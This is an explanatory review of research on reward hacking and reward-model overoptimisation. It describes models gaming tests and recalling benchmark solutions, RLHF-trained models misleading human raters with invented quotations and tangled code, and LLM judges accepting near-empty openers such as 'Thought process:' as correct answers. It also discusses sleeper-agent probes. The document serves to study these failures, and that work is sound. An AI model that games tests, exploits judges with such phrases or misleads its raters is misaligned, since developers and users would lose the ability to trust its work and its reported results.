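The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory the rest. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release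 notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Private training environments may be better or worse than these benchmarks. But according to the audits, many of the faults come from the source of the tasks, since programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change and not every valid solution. A training set built from the same kind of material would probably have the same problem.

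### Cheating that no reward taught

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two different things, which encourages people to assume that a coding model that cheats in use was rewarded for the same trick in training. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model in training earns a high reward through behaviour that the developer didn't want to reward, as the CoastRunners boat did. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in the prompt, for instance by rewriting the tests that a user asked it to pass. Task gaming can be identified from the model's behaviour alone, and it doesn't show what the training rewarded.

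Task gaming and reward exploitation often occur together, as they did in Anthropic's coding environments, but they can also occur separately. A model that learns flattery from a faulty reward model exploits its reward without gaming any stated task. Thaman's benchmark detects task gaming but can't show whether R1-Zero's training ever rewarded an exploit. The distinction is unclear only for a model that pursues reward for its own sake, because it would treat the training reward as another task to game.

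*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) gives the clearest case of task gaming without a faulty reward. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems whose prompts included a few test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. They first collected answers under a system prompt that urged the model to pass the tests by any means, and 28% of the answers were hacks. They then drew ten answers per problem, kept only those without hacks, and checked these with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples with no known hacks.

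Next they removed the system prompt from the honest examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they trained on the same examples with the prompt left in, it hacked less.

The reasoning before each honest answer probably explains the effect. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. With the prompt removed, the model was learning to think about the tests without being told to, and on new problems that thinking sometimes led to a hack. A hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own text can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in other models. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, though still more than when the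 prompt was kept. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have been the most direct test of whether the reasoning caused the effect, but the experimenters didn't do this.

They also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading, which seems right. The ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model could learn to hack when told to. Inoculation prompting uses the same effect to limit what a model learns from its hacks, so training on hacks with the prompt probably produces less hacking than training on them without it.

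The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the experimenters say the mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models hack today. But it does show that a correct verdict on every final answer doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, even on problems like those in training. There may be other routes to the same result. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites experiments in which models picked up task gaming from documents about reward hacking, and mentions the speculation that a perfectly sound reward could teach a persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

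Developers need to repair the reward code, but that may not be enough. A repair stops training from rewarding an exploit, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the loopholes before training also prevented the wider misalignment. One reason repairs may fall short is that it is hard to find every loophole. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting alongside efforts to find weak environments, because those efforts will miss some hacks. If a model keeps cheating after its developer has closed every known loophole, the cause could be an undiscovered loophole, a habit left over from earlier training, or reasoning the model learned from honest examples. More work on the tests would address only the undiscovered loophole.

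## A learned reward model pushed too far in a controlled experiment

Unlike a test suite, a learned reward model has no rules that a developer can read, so the main way to find its errors is to compare its scores with the human judgements it imitates. Doing this throughout a training run takes a lot of human labelling, because the language model's outputs keep changing and people would have to judge new ones at every stage. The effects are also often so small that each measurement needs many labels.

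Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the same outputs with the gold model, without using the gold scores in the optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the only systematic study of over-optimisation and says other work had offered only anecdotes.

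In this experiment, the proxy's score is R_train and the gold model's score is R_human. The proxy is only meant to copy the gold model, so any gap between the two scores is a reward-model failure, even if the gold model scores answers badly. The gold model is also easier to copy than people are, because its preference labels always favor the answer it scores higher, whereas human raters often disagree.

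Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% of them to test the proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised the language models, most of which had 1.2 billion parameters, with best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. They left out the KL penalty except when they were studying it.

### The two curves

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted one curve for each method:

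Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores 0. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means the gain wears off sooner. Both coefficients depend on the reward model, and the values for one method don't apply to the other.

The best-of-N curve is easy to work through with invented values, here α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold score |
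|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The gold score for best-of-N peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5 here. Drawing 22,000 samples gives the same gold score as drawing 147, although the proxy score is higher with 22,000. The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance, but getting there in this example would take an impractical 200 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the number of samples per prompt because it changes the language model itself. Its gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

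Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-N formula is stronger because they settled on it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they think it probably fails near the start of training. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score a developer normally sees.

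Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only a fraction of a point of gold score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they observed to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, without limit. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. They had seen this in other experiments with the same kind of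 set-up, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

### What size, data and the KL penalty changed

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. With reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as they grew. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

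Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The proxies therefore lacked information about how the gold model scores responses, which repeated training on the same labels couldn't add.

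A larger language model exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes. They also thought neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

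The KL penalty also made the proxy score more misleading, because it raised the score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the policy.

### The gap outside the experiment

The main limitation of the experiment, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it can't measure the gap between people's labels and what those people want, because it defines the gold score as the truth. They cite the robot hand's false grasp as an example of that gap.

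"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also cautions that its results might not transfer from a synthetic judge to human ones, because reward models resemble one another. The gold model and its proxies all come from the GPT-3 family, so a proxy may share mistakes with the gold model that it wouldn't share with a person. If so, the experiment would understate how far a proxy drifts from human judgement. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence about real training than any particular peak.

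### Several reward models instead of one

If each reward model has its own blind spots, an answer that exploits one of them may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues tested this by training five proxies and combining their scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest of the five scores, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

Averaging scores from several proxies can still leave a model free to exploit a single faulty one. Suppose an answer that exploits one of five proxies scores 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while a sound answer scores 0.6 on all five. The exploit has the higher mean, 0.7 to 0.6. The sound answer ranks first if each answer is judged by its lowest score, 0.6 to 0.3. It also ranks first under the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces the exploit's score to about 0.49 and leaves the sound answer at 0.6.

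Coste and colleagues followed the gold-and-proxy design with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the language model had 1.4 billion. In some versions, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. They reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with single proxies.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement eliminated over-optimisation in the main tests. Taking the mean also eliminated it with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. All three methods achieved higher final gold scores than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Those percentages depend on where the score's zero lies, so a direct comparison of answers is easier to interpret. With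 noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' answers higher than a single proxy's on about 58% of prompts, a moderate advantage.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and they eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. The penalty alone prevented over-optimisation only at a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and a significant part of the gain was lost. Training five proxies takes fairly little compute because they all start from the same pretrained network. Four proxies were enough for most of the benefit.

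The five proxies shared a pretrained network and training data, which saved compute but limited the protection. They differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order in which they saw the examples, so they will tend to disagree when a score depends on those differences. If all five learned from the data to favor longer answers, even the lowest score for a long answer would be too high. Randomly flipping labels doesn't test for this, because it simulates raters who disagree rather than raters who share a mistake.

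In one set of sample answers, models had to name the closest airport to Seattle. After reinforcement learning on a single proxy, the model named the airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The models trained on cautious ensembles wrote more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east of the city, so at least one of those distances was wrong. An ensemble can bring the training reward closer to the gold model's scores, but it can't correct for factual errors that the gold model doesn't penalize.

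### Updating the reward model during training

A more direct remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the language model changes, as OpenAI and DeepMind did with video clips in 2017. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a training run covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

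R(d) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from retraining. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single stage would yield a gold score of about 5.4, and four stages would add about 2.8. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become too short.

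Fresh labels cost money, and retraining a large reward model takes computing time. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a cheaper method, R2M, which updates part of the reward model at every training step without new human labels. They give the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this pattern until training collapsed. Raters are unlikely to prefer repeated apologies to an answer, so this is most likely a reward-model failure, but it is a single illustrative case, not a measurement.

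R2M gives the reward model access to the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A small added component combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer, giving the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each update to the language model, R2M takes a group of answers to the same prompt and trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, treating the highest as preferred. Another term in the training objective spreads out the scores within a group, since they otherwise tend to bunch together late in training. R2M updates only the added component and the output layer, which limits the computation needed.

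Huang and colleagues tested R2M on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, among others. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, was 28.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.5% with R2M. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

It is less clear why R2M should correct a reward model's mistakes, because the labels come from the reward model itself. If the reward model favours apologies, an apologetic answer will rank first in its group, and the update will treat it as the better answer. Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states carry extra information about human preferences. They found that, in the deeper layers, answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the Llama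 model's win rate fell to 25.4%, below its win rate without R2M.

Another comparison suggests that self-labelling alone can do harm. When Huang and colleagues updated only the output layer, using scores from the original reward model and no hidden states, the summarisation win rate dropped to 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for a reward model they didn't update. The hidden states therefore seem to matter, but higher win rates don't show that R2M would have stopped the apologies. The best way to test that would be to take a reward model with a similar known fault, train with and without R2M, and have people judge the outputs.

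Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model became more accurate. The original ranked 72.3% of held-out pairs correctly, and the R2M versions reached 77.4% and 78.6% by the end of training. Researchers usually rate reward models by this kind of accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how reliable a model will remain when a policy is optimised against it.

### Why a more accurate reward model can still fail

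Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested that measure directly (they are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied human raters). They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gain that its language model achieved:

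(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

More accurate reward models tended to produce larger gains. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy often led to different results. In reinforcement learning, the language model trained on the most accurate reward model ranked about as well, on average, as if it had come second every time. These ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were. Commercial reward models differ in many more ways, so accuracy may be an even weaker predictor of their results.

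Accuracy would be enough in the simple case of independent, normally distributed noise, because a proxy's accuracy a would then determine the fraction of each extra proxy point that is a real gain. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it also has a short exact form:

fraction = cos²(πa)

At 75% accuracy, half of the predicted gain would be real, and at 90%, about 90% of it would be. The actual results included outliers that this relation doesn't explain. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score barely declined under heavy optimisation. With another, it declined for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies tested against the first.

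Accuracy doesn't show the difference because it is an average over a fixed set of comparisons, while optimisation favours whatever scores highest. Suppose 1% of the test comparisons involve a needless apology, and the reward model wrongly prefers the answer with the apology every time. This lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point, but a language model trained on it may then apologise in every answer. Similarly, the robot critic had a good overall figure even though it could hardly tell one drawer from another.

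Coste and colleagues found a similar mismatch among proxies that differed only in their random seed. The proxy with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise in best-of-N sampling, but others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence to the contrary, that proxies with equal losses are about equally robust whatever their size and data. Both findings may be right, because held-out loss can distinguish a tiny proxy trained on little data from a large one trained on plenty and still fail to rank proxies that are nearly alike.

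Better tests help somewhat. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when it was tested on telling very good answers from middling ones. This makes sense, because the language model soon stops giving poor answers during training. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation between test results and reinforcement learning outcomes, from 0.64 to at most 0.69. Testing on answers from the language model they later optimised brought no consistent improvement.

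### Near-empty answers that model judges marked correct

Some verifiers check responses against a reference answer instead of a rubric. The verifier receives a question, the reference answer and the trained model's response, then classifies the response as agreeing with the reference or not. The reward is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. This looks safer than predicting what people prefer, since the verifier is given the correct answer.

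Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when one of their training runs collapsed. The responses of the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

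They then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Some were openers like these in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None contained an answer, so every yes was an error. The table gives each judge's average error rate across all ten responses and five benchmarks, and its highest error rate for any one response on one benchmark. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

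| Judge | Average error rate | Worst error rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
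| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

This is a clear reward-model failure. The criterion was whether the response matched the reference, and no rater would say a blank space does. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and a correct judgment didn't require more time or expertise.

The averages also understate the danger for some judges, because a model in training needs to find only one response that works and will then repeat it. General-Verifier, a judge trained for this kind of checking, had an average error rate below 10% but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in another mathematics benchmark.

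The usual check, which compares a judge with people on ordinary responses, would not have caught the fault either. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's judgments closely matched people's on those responses, but it still accepted two thirds of the near-empty ones. Ordinary test responses are attempts at an answer, so they don't test whether a judge rejects blanks.

Choosing a larger judge didn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest error rate but hardly agreed with people. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined fairly low error rates with good agreement, but error rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that size helped, because they trained each proxy on labels from the gold model, whereas these judges were general-purpose models following a prompt.

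Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average error rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the larger model's error rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 87.6% to zero. A plausible reason is that the judge could no longer work on the question and had only two answers to compare. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers agree.

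Zhao and colleagues also repaired the judge through training. They started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence as incorrect. Such sentences typically describe the plan for a solution without carrying out any of it. Zhao's team added these examples to the original data, checked that none matched the ten test responses, and trained two Qwen models, which they called Master-RMs, on the combined data.

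The smaller Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses, down from 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. Most of that improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, since Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and trained on those examples alone, accepted 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions made the most difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. It did not make the judge too strict, since Master-RM's agreement with people was 0.90, against 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

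The repair worked on phrases that the judge had not seen in training, so the judge had learned more than a list. But the ten test responses were fixed, while a model in training can keep trying new ones. Zhao and colleagues found further phrases by searching for text similar to those they already knew, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "mental process", on 16.1% of the GSM8K problems. They also note that their added examples cover only the beginnings of solutions. Phrases from the end of a solution, where a model claims to have checked its work, might also fool a judge.

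## Human raters who approve more wrong answers after training

Wen and colleagues studied wrong answers that people accept, whereas a person would have rejected the near-empty responses that fooled the model judges. They trained language models with RLHF, hired new raters to judge outputs from before and after training, and compared the raters' verdicts with the correct answers.

The reading task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, which has algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

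The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The ten programming raters, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output.

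Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For the programming experiment, the reward came from a simple check of two tests.

| Task and training reward | Approval (change, points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
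|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the study as an example, gives the change for the general reward model as −1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, the raters' error rate exceeded the 50% expected from random guessing.

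These figures also show where the extra approval went. The error rate is the share of answers wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, while approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. The change in wrongly approved answers is therefore

(change in error rate + change in approval − change in correctness) / 2

For the general reward model, this comes to (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the increase was in wrong answers. The same is true of the programming task if correctness did not change.

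In reading, error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In programming, they rose for 90%, so a few gullible raters can't account for the result. The programming figure is only nine of ten people, though, and the average increase there is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setting). The raters didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. In reading, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

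### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both the original reading-comprehension model and the trained one invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. On one question about open-access publishing, both argued for the wrong option. The original model made general remarks about costs, while the trained one made up quotations full of economic statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked genuine sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Raters can't catch this by searching the passage, as they can with an invented quotation, because the sentence is there and has only been taken out of context.

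Before training, the model often revealed its mistakes by defending one option and then shifting to the other. After training, its arguments defended the same option throughout, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot. Raters on the reading task became more likely to mark wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. When raters on the programming task approved wrong answers, they mostly reported 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

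The trained programming model wrote harder-to-read code, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, but some of the trained model's passed all three to five tests the rater wrote. In one example, the original program passed 58.3% of the full APPS test suite and the trained one only 26.8%, yet the trained program passed every test the rater tried. It also avoided the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

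### A clear question and too little time

After training, new raters approved 18 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers than before. At least that increase is an approval failure, because exploiting only the reward's own mistakes would have given raters no reason to approve more wrong answers. Some of the problem may still lie in the reward. Even after training, raters rejected about a third of the wrong reading answers and half of the wrong programs, and wherever one of these earned a high reward, the reward was set too high relative to the human judgment it was meant to represent.

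The approval criterion was clear, since raters only had to decide which of two answers was correct, or whether a program worked. For the reading questions, three to five people without a time limit had established the right answer, so careful readers could apply the criterion. But the raters had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed. Rewording the instruction wouldn't have fixed this lack of time.

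Approval of wrong answers rose by 23.5 points with the general reward model and by 24.1 with the task-specific one. The general model learned from a looser question, since Chatbot Arena users pick the reply they prefer, but this can't be the main cause of the rise because the two increases are so similar.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, and they list the effect of raters' ability as an open question. The argument that the time limit was to blame depends on results from people who answered the same questions without one. More time may help less on other tasks. For example, people missed errors in summaries even without a time limit.

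### Two tests that imitated the raters

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study instead. Raters in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the original model could pass.

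This reward, based on two tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. The full test suite, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so the two tests predicted human approval better than correctness did.

This reward is code, and its failure meets the definition of a reward-code failure because nobody wants to reward a program that fails most of its tests. It is also an approval failure because the researchers deliberately copied the weakness from the raters. A reward model that copied the same raters perfectly would have had much the same weakness.

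The right fix depends on whether the developer has a standard other than the raters' verdict. APPS already contained dozens of further tests, so running all of them would have repaired this reward. If the raters' verdict were the only standard, the raters would need better ways to check programs.

### Training on the correct answers

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, R*. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions per task. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment.

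The control suggests that wrong answers become more convincing because of the reward used, not because of reinforcement learning by itself. The programming comparison is cleaner because the reward still ran tests and only the selection of tests changed. In the reading comparison, the oracle reward ignored the arguments, so training did not favor persuasive ones. Many raters found them unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. That run therefore doesn't show what would happen if the reward depended on both a correct answer and a good argument for it.

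Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They adapted it from earlier work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, in this case by writing flawed code. The probe's score measures how reliably it ranks bad outputs above good ones, and 50% is chance. It scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but its best score on the RLHF-trained programming model was hardly better than chance, even after a search over many settings.

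One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent's trigger leaves a distinct trace, while the RLHF-trained model may have no internal signal that separates its wrong programs from its right ones. Wen and colleagues didn't test this. Still, the result means that a detector's success against planted deception is poor evidence that it will catch errors from an ordinary-looking reward.

### What the reward model could see

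The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They set out to extend the study and became suspicious when their retrained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

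Chandna and colleagues then found in the code that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so each scored arguments it couldn't check. The language model didn't receive the whole passage either, because the code cut it to under 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. Accuracy in the original experiment went from about 52% to about 50%, close to chance for a question with two options. Training under these conditions could improve little except the model's arguments.

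In their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the language model and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased. They conclude that the original setup was unrealistic and probably inflated the effect a great deal, although they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

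Chandna and colleagues go further than their results allow when they say that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking. In another run, they removed the passages but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the model or the prompts must also have mattered. Flat accuracy also doesn't show that people wouldn't have been misled, since Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers while accuracy hardly moved. Settling this would require new raters, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also tested only one of the three settings.

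The original forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and his co-authors. They say the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to simulate flawed supervision, and that they never rewarded deceiving people. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent raters who don't have time to check a long article. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

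The reply is only partly convincing. A reward model without the passage poorly imitates a rater who has it for three minutes and can at least look up a quotation. A reader of the post also objected that the paper had presented its setup as standard practice and contrasted it with experiments that use rewards designed to be exploited. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the restricted inputs, which is slightly unfair. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

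The control run slightly supports Wen and colleagues. The reading model became more accurate with the oracle reward, so if that run used the same shortened passages, it is too strong to say that the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But unlike the two reward models, the oracle could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The programming result is less exposed to this criticism. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues themselves would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The two-test reward was also disclosed from the start. However, this setting had only ten raters.

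The critique doesn't undermine the human measurements, since people did approve more of the wrong answers they were shown, whatever produced those answers. But the study can't establish how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, especially in models that can solve the task. A more capable model might argue better for wrong answers, but it can also earn more reward by answering correctly.

### Whether help makes raters harder to fool

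If the raters' poor judgement causes the effect, helping them judge better should reduce it. None of the recent experiments repeats Wen and colleagues' training with assisted human raters, but several test parts of this idea.

Simply giving people more opportunity to check answers has had disappointing results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with help from a language model, in fields where they were unlikely to know more than the model. The second study recruited more committed participants and let them check claims at length with an unrestricted internet search. Neither study found an overall advantage for the assisted groups. However, the aim was to beat a model that was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' study faced a model that was often wrong.

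Showing raters an assistant's opinion can make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked the factual accuracy of text. When they saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unassisted raters on examples where the assistant was wrong. Neither search results alone nor a debate helped or hurt, perhaps because the raters ignored both.

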